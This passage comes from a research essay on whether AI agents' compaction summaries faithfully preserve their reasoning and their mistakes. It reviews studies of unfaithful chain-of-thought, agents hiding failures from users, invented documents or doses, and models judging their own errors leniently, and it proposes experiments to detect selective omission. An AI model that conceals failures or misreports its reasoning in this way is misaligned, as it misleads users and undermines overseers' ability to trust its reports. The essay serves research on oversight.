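A compactor that copied the sentence about small transactions word for word would close the second gap and still give the wrong cause. Researchers have studied the first gap for years but have done very little work on the second in agents.

### Planting a cue

Most experiments on the first gap work like the one with the sample script:

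1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the cue.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

Only the cue changed between the two questions, so the cue probably caused the switch in answers. If the reasoning covers only anatomy or chemistry, it leaves out that cause.

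Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for this research. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave models cues, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern in position. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, Turpin and colleagues compared responses to similar questions and didn't alter the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later replication, questions whether this dependence is a good measure of faithfulness.

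In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and other researchers at Anthropic applied the cue method, with six kinds of cue, to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the cue out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting cues, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

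Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a cue and once with each of the six kinds of cue, for 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases and a cue about an earlier answer in 35.5 per cent.

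These rates depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for the professor's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The 50-point difference between the DeepSeek and ByteDance models is probably real, but smaller differences may not be. The models are also open-weight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well over a year old, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to a current Claude or GPT model.

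Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint helps it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, their reasoning may rarely mention a shortcut that worked.

### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

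A reasoning model first writes its reasoning and then the answer the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue and searched both texts for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the cue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the cue | 0.5% | 11.8% |

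These answers aren't summaries, but they are what a compactor has to work with when the harness has removed the reasoning. The table allows a rough estimate of what each gap costs. If $R$ means that the reasoning mentions the cue and $A$ that the answer does, then

$$P(A) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R) + P(\neg R)\,P(A \mid \neg R) \approx 0.88 \times 0.37 + 0.12 \times 0.04 \approx 0.33.$$

If every cue mentioned in the reasoning had also appeared in the answer, the result would have been about 0.88. Most of the loss therefore happened between the reasoning and the answer.

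DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, but in 92.5 per cent of cases the cue appeared only in its reasoning. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 19.6 per cent. A harness that discards reasoning would therefore lose nearly all of DeepSeek's acknowledgements but a far smaller share of Qwen's.

Keyword matching is a crude test. It misses paraphrases, and it counts the word "consistent" as a mention of a cue about an earlier answer, though that word can easily appear by chance in several thousand tokens of reasoning. An output can also mention a cue without stating that the cue decided the answer. About 6.5 per cent of the outputs hit a length limit, which could have cut some off before they mentioned the cue.

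When a model that often hid the cue left it out, its answer was usually a single letter with no reason given. A compactor could at least recognize that the reason is missing. A smaller group of answers gave a false reason. In one medical question, the cue pointed to the claim that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits form on a catheter. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained an argument for a different option, that diabetes increases the risk of urinary infections, but its answer chose the cued option and explained that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, with fewer minerals to form deposits. According to Young, that explanation appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A compactor that read only the answer could copy it accurately and still record an invented reason.

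### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Critics of these experiments object that omitting a cue from the written reasoning is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that calling reasoning unfaithful whenever it omits a cue assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out as a neat step-by-step story. A model can read "the answer is (A)" and use it without writing anything about it, much as the bookshop agent can copy a number from a sample script.

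Some tests of individual reasoning steps fit this view. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether removing a step changes the answer, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of film reviews and school mathematics. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of steps were necessary in this sense. These models can probably classify a film review without writing out any reasoning, which would explain why few steps were necessary there. In OpenAI's o4-mini, 74 to 88 per cent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, so training seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the task.

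*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, which evaluates AI models, tested what happens when a model can't use the cue without reasoning. The researchers chose mathematics questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so the model couldn't guess from a list, and a correct answer meant that it had used the cue. The researchers wrote 131 cues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues discuss a puzzle by email, which asks how long a piece of pasta was if a donkey eats three inches and eight remain. One adds that the target is the solution plus four. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15.

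METR measured how much a cue required written reasoning by asking the model to solve it without any. The three cues it had copied from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model tested. For cues that the models could solve only by reasoning, METR found three possible cases of unfaithful reasoning in 21,272 runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

This result uses a relaxed standard. Reasoning passes if it either states that the model used the cue or shows every major step from the cue to the answer. In METR's example, a model writes that it saw "multiply 8 and 2" in a dream and then works through the rest of the calculation. The reasoning passes, although it misstates where the numbers came from. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to mention the cue, the models were unreliable even with complex cues. Because the models otherwise ignored many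 of the cues, METR also used an unnatural prompt to make them rely on the cues, and this prompt could have made them mention the cues more often.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the question and the reasoning, but not the cue, and asked it whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a cue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of the others. It did almost as well with trivial cues that the reasoning often didn't mention. So a reader can infer a cause from reasoning that never mentions it, for instance when a correct answer appears with no working that leads to it.

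A summary is unlikely to preserve that evidence. The detector read the whole chain of thought, including failed attempts and sudden jumps. A compactor usually reduces this to one sentence, such as "solved the problem; the answer is 15", which doesn't show whether the model used the cue.

METR's result also suggests that a summary is more likely to explain a decision correctly when the decision took several steps of reasoning. To find out why a script overwrote 40 prices, the bookshop agent probably has to compare files, rule out explanations and keep track of intermediate results, so most of what led it to the diagnosis should be in its reasoning. Picking a batch size takes no such work, so a summary drawn from that reasoning is less likely to explain the choice correctly.

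### What the summarizer receives

Whether a compactor can report the agent's reasoning depends on what the harness sends it. By default, OpenCode leaves reasoning blocks in the history that the model summarizes, and its prompt instructs the model to include the agent's decisions and the reasons for them. Salle and colleagues deleted those blocks before summarization, which lowered GPT-5.4's scores somewhat, but the prompt still included that instruction. Without the blocks, a compactor can use any reason the agent gave in a visible message, leave the reason out, or reconstruct one from the agent's actions.

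Even when a harness keeps the reasoning, the developer may not have its full text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs show developers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that these summaries are much shorter than the reasoning and sometimes misrepresent it. The full reasoning is sent in encrypted form, which the provider's servers can read. When an agent runs on such a model, a harness that sends the transcript to a separate summarizer as plain text, as Pi does, can therefore include at most the provider's summary of the reasoning.

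| Setup | Agent's reasoning available to the summarizer |
|---|---|
| OpenCode's default | The reasoning blocks still in the history |
| OpenCode with reasoning removed first | None |
| OpenAI's compaction service | The encrypted reasoning items in the request |
| Anthropic's compaction service | Not specified in its overview |
| Separate summarizer, plain text, open-weight agent | The raw reasoning, if the harness includes it |
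| Separate summarizer, plain text, proprietary agent | At most the provider's short summary |

OpenAI's *Compact conversation* lists reasoning among the items developers send for compaction, and OpenAI describes the encrypted result as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning". This setup is the most likely to preserve the original reasons, but outsiders can't check whether it does. Developers also have little room to ask for better reasons. OpenAI says custom compaction instructions can cause the service to drop later reasoning items on models from version 6.2 onwards, and it has deprecated those instructions.

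Anthropic's documentation is clearer about recent turns that a developer keeps word for word. With the newer mechanism, they can keep their reasoning under certain conditions. With the older one, Anthropic tells developers to strip the reasoning from the turns they put back, or to let the API drop it. The messages and tool calls stay intact, but the reasoning is gone before the next compaction summarizes those turns.

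Causes other than compaction can also remove an agent's reasoning. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or one linked to it, can read it. If somebody continues the conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic drops the reasoning without returning an error. *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, an unofficial description of Anthropic's coding agent, reports that the agent normally preserves reasoning blocks but has a separate procedure for cleaning them up. Inspect, the harness from UK AISI, has a mode that clears reasoning from older turns before altering any tool results. That mode writes no summary, so an agent that later needs its reasons has to work them out again.

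### From a batch size to a database limit

The bookshop agent's choice of 50 records per batch can show what happens when the harness removes the agent's reasoning before each compaction. As before, the harness kills the script that moves the last 300 records when the script reaches its time limit.

| Stage | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | "Batches of 50 will keep each transaction small." |
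| Message to the owner | "Moving the last 300 records in batches of 50." |
| Tool output | Four progress lines, then exit code 143 |
| First summary | "Uses batches of 50 because larger batches time out." |
| Second summary | "Database limit: 50 records per batch." |

The agent's history doesn't support the compactor's explanation that the agent used small batches to avoid timeouts. The agent chose the batch size before anything timed out, the batches that timed out were the small ones, and nobody tried a larger batch. The explanation sounds plausible because timeouts are a common reason to use small batches. The compactor had small batches and a timeout in its input, and its prompt told it to explain the agent's decisions.

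When the history is compacted a second time, the compactor no longer has the original events. It shortens the explanation, and one agent's supposed motive now reads as a fact about the database.

A month later, the owner asks the agent to add 60,000 old orders to the same database. The agent plans 1,200 batches and warns her that the database can't accept more than 50 records at a time. She may pay for a larger database to avoid a limit that doesn't exist. The original reasoning would have done less damage. It also left out the sample script, but "keeps each transaction small" describes a preference, so another agent could try batches of 500 without contradicting it.

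Checking the summary against the trajectory could easily miss the mistake, because the trajectory contains both a batch size of 50 and a timeout. The check would have to compare the order of events to catch it.

Not every reconstructed reason becomes established like this one. Compactors write much of their unsupported reasoning anew each time. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* reports that in the OpenClaw audit, only 5.3 per cent of unsupported decisions and open tasks were still there three summaries later. Many invented reasons probably disappear or are replaced, though some of those counted as gone may only have been reworded, as this one was when it became a database limit.

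A more careful entry would separate the decision from the evidence for it: "Batches of 50. Reason given at the time: keeps transactions small. Larger batches not tested." The words "reason given at the time" matter because the compactor has access to what the agent wrote but not to what determined the choice. If the harness has removed the reasoning, the entry should read "reason not recorded". This helps the next agent less than an explanation would, but it leaves open whether larger batches would work, which the agent could test with one batch of 500.

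Harnesses could also prompt the agent to state its reason in a visible message whenever it makes an important decision, since those messages remain after the reasoning is discarded. Young's results suggest that this would help less with some models than with others. The message might omit what was in the reasoning or, as with the catheter question, replace it with something that sounds better.

### Testing whether summaries match the reasoning

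*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) comes close to testing the second gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote out their reasoning before they summarized a claim from a source text. A judge model then sorted 5,640 chains of reasoning into categories, including one for cases where the model planned to report the claim accurately but then wrote an inaccurate summary. This shows that researchers can compare reasoning with a summary case by case. But the models were summarizing someone else's text immediately after reasoning about it, while a compactor has to report why an agent made a choice many steps earlier.

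A model may also misjudge its own earlier reasoning when rereading it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which studied unfaithful reasoning without planted cues, had models reread their solutions in a separate conversation and look for clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions. A compactor that reread reasoning this critically might catch a bad argument, but it would also cast doubt on many sound ones.

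No published study appears to have compared compaction summaries with the agent's own earlier reasoning. Researchers could do this with the sample script. They would run an agent many times with the script set to either 50 or 200, and keep the runs in which the agent's choice followed the script. They would then compact each of these trajectories three times: with the raw reasoning, with a short summary of it, and with no reasoning. An open-weight model would be easiest to use, because the researchers could read everything it wrote.

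A judge would then score each summary twice, once against the agent's stated reasoning and once against the known cause. A summary that repeats "keeps each transaction small" matches the reasoning but not the cause. A compactor that uses the sample script in an old tool output might write that the agent copied the batch size from that script, which is correct but contradicts the agent's stated reason. If the judge gave only one score for faithfulness, it would pass the first summary and fail the second.

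## Whether agents leave out what reflects badly on them

The bookshop agent's first summary presented the overwritten prices as restored, although two were still wrong, and left out the promise to list them. Both errors make the agent look better. But the same summary also left out the agent's refusal to copy customers' card numbers, which reflects well on it. A compactor that drops many facts will drop some embarrassing ones, so a single summary can't show whether the compactor is biased towards the agent.

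### Three explanations for a missing mistake

The simplest explanation is that the next agent didn't need the fact. An agent can move the remaining 1,800 records without knowing about two wrong prices, and a developer may want summaries to leave out earlier mistakes. If this explanation is right, a compactor will drop neutral facts just as often when they are equally useless for the remaining work.

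Training could also cause this. Developers reward models for solving tasks and for answers that people or grading models approve of. Reports of finished work tend to earn approval, so a model may learn to write them and carry the habit into its summaries. A compactor with this habit would write that the prices had been restored, whether it or another agent had run the script.

The model may also treat its own mistakes more leniently than identical mistakes by another agent. In code review experiments, models rated the same faulty code more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier work. A model that rates its own error as minor could leave it out of a short summary without any intention to deceive.

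All three explanations could also apply if cheating agents turned out to drop the rules they were breaking.

One objection to the second and third explanations is that the agent is the main reader of its own summary. It may gain something by hiding a failure from a user, but it will probably work worse afterwards if it hides the failure from itself. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents completed far fewer tasks when their history falsely reported a success. Training that rewards finished tasks should therefore teach a compactor to record its errors.

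The objection is strong for errors that interfere with later work, such as a corrupted file. It is weaker for the two wrong prices, which don't hinder the transfer of the other records and which the owner might not discover for months. It also assumes that the compactor rates serious errors as important. A lenient compactor would rate a serious error as minor and omit it, even if the omission harmed its own work.

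### Failures that agents don't report to users

Agents often conceal failures from users when they can't do what the user asked. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file. The instructions did not encourage the agent to hide anything. The researchers define upward deception by comparing the agent's final report $R_f$ with its trajectory $\tau$:

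$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g).$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, and $\Phi$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The condition holds when the report looks like a success but the trajectory shows a failure, whatever the agent intended.

GPT-5, which was also one of the 11 models tested, judged whether each answer disclosed the problem. An agent that guessed or invented something counted as honest if it made that clear. Each type of obstacle had 40 tasks, and the table gives the share in which the agent did not disclose the problem.

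| Obstacle | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open the file | 63% | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| The file lacks the information | 76% | 55% | 90% |
| The agent can't open the file, but a similar one is in the folder | 54% | 2.5% | 90% |
| The agent has no tool to download the file | 72% | 30% | 97.5% |
| The file doesn't exist online | about 60% | 0% | 82.5% |

To count in the third row, the agent also had to base its answer on the similar file without disclosing the switch. In the last type of task, agents invented the missing document in about 45 per cent of cases without saying so. GPT-5 never did this in that task, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's training against deception. But when it had no download tool, GPT-5 concealed the failure in 72.5 per cent of cases.

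The agents often gave misleading answers when the evidence of failure was still available to them, so forgetting can't explain those answers. One agent could not find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, but still gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation.

Guo and colleagues suggest that models conceal failures because training emphasizes answers that look helpful and complete, and because tool errors reach the model as short messages that it can easily treat as minor. Their further tests fit this account. When they removed the fixed answer format that some tasks had required, such as a choice from several options, concealment fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for one DeepSeek model, from 95 to 72.5 for Kimi K2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 for GLM-4.5. Explicitly telling the models to report problems and not to guess also reduced concealment, but they still concealed between 25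 and 50 per cent of failures.

The effect of the format suggests that some agents hide a failure because the required answer has no place to report it. A compaction prompt with headings for progress and next steps but none for unresolved errors might have the same effect. However, these experiments tested only answers to users.

The percentages also do not show how often agents conceal failures in ordinary use, because every task contained an obstacle. The models date from 2025 or earlier. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 6,623 failures that users had described. The agent appeared to succeed without doing what the user wanted in only 127 of them (1.9 per cent). For example, one user asked for failing tests to pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The 1.9 per cent figure probably understates the problem, since users can describe only the failures they notice.

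An agent's false report to a user can also enter a later compaction summary. Suppose an agent tells the user it has read a file that it couldn't open. The compactor then receives both the tool's error and the false claim. If the compactor copies the claim, the summary misleads the next agent even if the compactor added nothing.

### What CompactionRL rewards

Training on answers to users may not explain what a model writes in a compaction summary, which users often don't see. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains models on the summaries themselves. This method is already used in training GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

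The training works as follows:

1. The model works on a programming task until it has fewer than 10,240 tokens of context left.
2. The same model writes a summary. It continues from the summary and, in most cases, the last two exchanges, which stay word for word. This can happen up to three times.
3. The final result earns a reward if it is correct.
4. The training applies this reward to everything the model wrote during the task, including the summaries.

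The reward counts for less the earlier a piece of text appears. For token $i$ in stretch $s$ of the run, the strength and direction of the training signal are

$$\widehat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}.$$

The term $A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ estimates how much better or worse things went after that token than a second model had predicted. $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote after the stretch ended, and $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1, so an early summary gets less credit or blame for the result than a late one.

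No part of this reward directly measures the accuracy of a summary. The researchers decided against a separate reward for summary quality because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details help the agent continue. If the final check in the bookshop compared all 3,000 prices, an agent that forgot the two wrong ones would lose the reward, and training would favour summaries that mention them. If the check only counted the records, a summary that falsely reported all prices as restored would earn the same reward as an accurate one.

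The results on programming tasks support the objection that hiding errors doesn't increase an agent's reward. One agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 per cent when only the model writing the summaries changed, so the reward depends on what the summaries contain. Training with CompactionRL raised the share of problems GLM-4.5-Air solved from 59.8 to 66.4 per cent, or to 64.5 per cent when the training signal excluded the summary text. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during full training, but shorter when the signal excluded them.

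One of the trained model's summaries recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had corrupted the source code. The agent began the next stretch by repairing that file and went on to succeed. So the reward favoured a frank account of the agent's own failures, probably because the final check would have failed if the file had stayed corrupted.

Claude Opus 5 judged faithfulness only after training, rating summaries from 79 problems on a scale from 0 to 5. The comparison model was trained similarly but without compaction.

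| What the summary should preserve | Comparison model | CompactionRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 | +0.33 |
| The current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 | +0.25 |
| Failures, diagnoses and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 | +0.10 |
| Valid next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 | +0.29 |

The record of failures improved least, as one would expect if recording a failure earns reward only when the failure affects the final result. But the differences between the rows could be due to chance. Even the overall improvement of 0.22, which also includes a score for usefulness, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42.

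These scores also don't show whether a summary favours the agent. Low-rated summaries sometimes omitted failures or declared the work finished too early, which makes the agent look better. But one of the comparison model's summaries made the agent's work look worse than it was by presenting an old database failure as current, even though a later test run had succeeded.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failures

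OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a confession, after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only how complete and accurate the confession is, and an admission can't lower the reward for the answer.

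In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without meeting those counts. In the confession, it reported that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it averaged 4.4 per cent. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If, hypothetically, the model broke instructions in 20 per cent of responses, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of those violations.

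The researchers also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled grader for both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, and their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty.

This supports the training explanation, since the same model can hide a failure in one text and admit it in another when the two are rewarded differently. It is weaker evidence of how an ordinary compactor behaves, because OpenAI had trained this model to confess. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the experiments were small.

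Confessions also depend on what the model recognizes as a failure. Almost all the missed violations occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty does little to address such errors.

A harness could ask for a confession just before compaction and attach it to the summary. The request would need to cover the earlier steps too, because OpenAI's confessions cover only the last answer, and the bookshop agent may have written its faulty script hundreds of steps earlier.

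### Leniency towards one's own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models favour themselves. The researchers had ten models rate actions such as changing code and forwarding confidential emails. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own output, either in an earlier turn or in the same response as the rating. The action was the same each time, so any difference in ratings had to come from how the researchers presented it.

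The models tended to rate actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared as their own. The effect occurred in every model, though not in every setting. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve code with a security flaw. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

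For code, the researchers could check the ratings against real test results. They calculated the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen incorrect one. This probability was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch came from an earlier turn and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same response. The leniency raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones.

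Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. Ratings usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. The effect appeared when the code was in the model's own turn, and was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the effect.

Anthropic's default compaction resembles the lenient condition, because the summary request follows the agent's own turns. Pi's separate request is closer to the baseline. If the leniency carries over to compaction, Pi's summaries should omit fewer of the agent's mistakes, even when both use the same model. But Khullar and colleagues did not study compaction or long agent runs, and a compactor chooses which facts to keep rather than rating them.

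A related bias concerns who gets the blame. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with an ambiguous cause, such as a timeout that either the server or the agent's settings could have caused. Six models each judged every account twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside reviewer, choosing each time between a fault of the agent and an external cause.

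In half the accounts, an agent worked with a person, and in the other half it worked with another agent. Models blamed an external cause in the agent's role but not in the other role in 5 to 31 of 100 accounts, depending on the model and on whether the agent worked with a person or another agent. The reverse happened in 1 to 10. GPT-5.1 showed little bias when the agent worked with a person, and blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of 100 accounts. When the agent worked with another agent, GPT-5.1 blamed an external cause only in the agent's role in 23 of 100.

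The models hadn't carried out any of these actions, so the assigned role alone shifted the blame. Forcing a choice about an ambiguous case also makes the bias easier to trigger. Training can reduce the bias. On financial questions where the researchers knew the true cause, they taught a small model to argue from both roles before it decided. In 5.4 per cent of cases, the trained model blamed an external cause when in the agent's role but not when in the other role, compared with 13.5 to 24.8 per cent for three larger models without this training.

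Not every study finds a strong bias. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and agents simulating people played a game involving risk in pairs and used a scale to divide the credit for good results and the blame for bad ones. The agents, which ran on Llama-3.3-70B, favoured themselves less than people did. They also chose the midpoint of the scale in 74 per cent of rounds, so some of the difference may reflect a tendency to choose the middle rather than a weaker bias.

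### Defining selective omission

None of these studies measured whether compaction summaries leave out unfavourable facts more often than comparable neutral ones. If $o_U$ is the share of unfavourable facts missing from the summaries and $o_N$ is the share missing among neutral facts of matched relevance, selective omission is

$$D = o_U - o_N.$$

If the compactor omits 45 per cent of the unfavourable facts and 30 per cent of the neutral ones, $D$ is 15 percentage points. A compactor that omits 60 per cent of both has worse recall but a $D$ of zero.

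Someone other than the compactor has to pick the facts from the full trajectory. Investigators of real incidents also need full records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

Poorly matched comparisons can make agents look biased when they aren't. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether agents are worse at tracing a planted fault to their own company than to another. At first the effect looked large. With six companies in the chain, GPT agents correctly identified the source in 6.1 per cent of cases when it was their own company and 37.2 per cent when it was another. For Claude agents, the figures were 18.5 and 63.8 per cent.

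The gap disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same distance from the fault. An agent at the point where the fault entered saw it in its incoming material, so it blamed the sender. Even with only one company, where nobody could favour their own, accuracy one step from the fault ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 per cent depending on where in the chain the fault entered.

Researchers can make the same error with compaction summaries. In ConPACT, the position of an instruction in the history strongly affected whether the summary kept it. If an agent makes most of its mistakes early in a run, a compactor that tends to drop early material will seem to omit mistakes because they reflect badly on the agent. Unfavourable facts should therefore be compared with neutral facts that have similar positions, lengths and numbers of mentions, and that are equally useful for the remaining work. If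 the unfavourable fact is unresolved, the neutral one should be too.

### Own trajectories and another model's

A model with a positive $D$ might leave out mistakes by any agent, not only its own. To test whether a model favours itself, researchers would have two models, A and B, each summarize its own trajectories and the other's. The figures in this table are invented.

| Writer of the summary | Agent in the trajectory | Unfavourable facts omitted | Neutral facts omitted | $D$ |
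|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| A | B | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| B | B | 40% | 28% | 12 points |
| B | A | 35% | 29% | 6 points |

Write $D_{AB}$ for the selective omission in A's summaries of B's trajectories. The average extra omission when a model summarizes its own work is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(D_{AA} - D_{AB}) + (D_{BB} - D_{BA})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(15-7)+(12-6)\big] = 7 \text{ points}.$$

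If A tends to omit unfavourable facts about any agent, both $D_{AA}$ and $D_{AB}$ rise, and the effect cancels out. If A's trajectories contain mistakes that are especially easy to overlook, both $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BA}$ rise, and this effect also cancels out. In this invented example, each model omits unfavourable facts about the other, by 6 or 7 points, and omits more of them about its own work.

The test would need a lot of data. With 400 facts behind each percentage in the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 7-point difference would run from about 0.5 to 13.5 points. The real interval would probably be wider, because this calculation treats every fact as independent, and facts from the same run tend to be kept or left out together.

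### Assigning the mistake at random

Even with careful matching, people can dispute whether two facts are equally relevant. Researchers can avoid this by deciding themselves which events count as mistakes. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used this approach to study how models learn from chance results.

Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools. According to a log, one had succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of its runs and the other in 50 to 70 per cent. The researcher scripted an earlier run that used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed. Every task appeared in all four combinations of tool and result, so differences between tasks couldn't affect the comparison.

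A model wrote a lesson from the earlier run. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run after being given the log, the earlier result and either the lesson or an irrelevant note. The table shows how often the new session chose the worse tool when the earlier run had used the better one, averaged over 11 models.

| Result of the earlier run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
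|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Success | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The effect of the lesson is the difference between the two columns' differences, $(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2$ percentage points. The log available in the session showed that the better tool was still better, but the lesson from one unlucky run sometimes outweighed this evidence. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1 per cent of cases after reading the lesson from a failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

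The models that chose the worse tool gave a failure too much weight rather than hiding it, but this isn't evidence against selective omission, because the writer had received an instruction written specifically for failed runs. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction for successful and failed runs and allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change, the figure fell from 11.6 to 3.1 per cent. A test of selective omission should therefore use the same compaction prompt for every history.

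The study also shows why researchers need to know the true cause of a failure. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". The same description could look like an excuse in a summary of the agent's own work.

For the bookshop, the researchers could use a supplier's file with two price columns. The agent picks one without asking the owner which is right, and imports the prices. Later, the owner writes that some prices need attention. A random draw decides which of three messages she sends:

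- The agent used last year's column, so 40 prices are wrong.
- The agent used the right column, but the supplier had entered 40 wrong figures.
- The agent used the right column, and the supplier has since announced 40 price changes.

In all three versions, the agent then enters 38 new prices from a list and still has two to correct. The harness compacts the history, and a judge checks whether the summary mentions those two prices. The agent made the same decision and has the same work left each time, so if summaries omit the prices more often in one version than another, usefulness can't be the reason. The agent's own model, the same model in a separate request (as in Pi), and a different model would each summarize every history.

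| Pattern in the summaries | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Equally frequent omission in all three versions | Ordinary loss |
| More omission after either kind of error than after a price change | A habit of reporting success |
| Most omission after the agent's error, whichever model writes the summary | A habit of sparing any agent blame |
| Most omission after the agent's error, mainly when the agent's own model writes the summary | Leniency towards itself |

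The judge should also record whether the summary gives the cause. A compactor could keep the two prices because the work requires them but omit that the agent had used the wrong column. That omission would hardly affect the agent's next steps, so the objection that hidden errors harm its own work would not apply. But it would matter to the owner, who might blame the supplier.

The last two patterns wouldn't rule out training as the cause, because training could also make a model lenient towards itself. Researchers could check this by repeating the test on the same model before and after training on its summaries. Li, Hou and colleagues already have suitable versions of GLM-4.5-Air, including one whose training signal excluded the summaries. If selective omission appeared only in the version trained on its summaries, the reward would be the likely cause.
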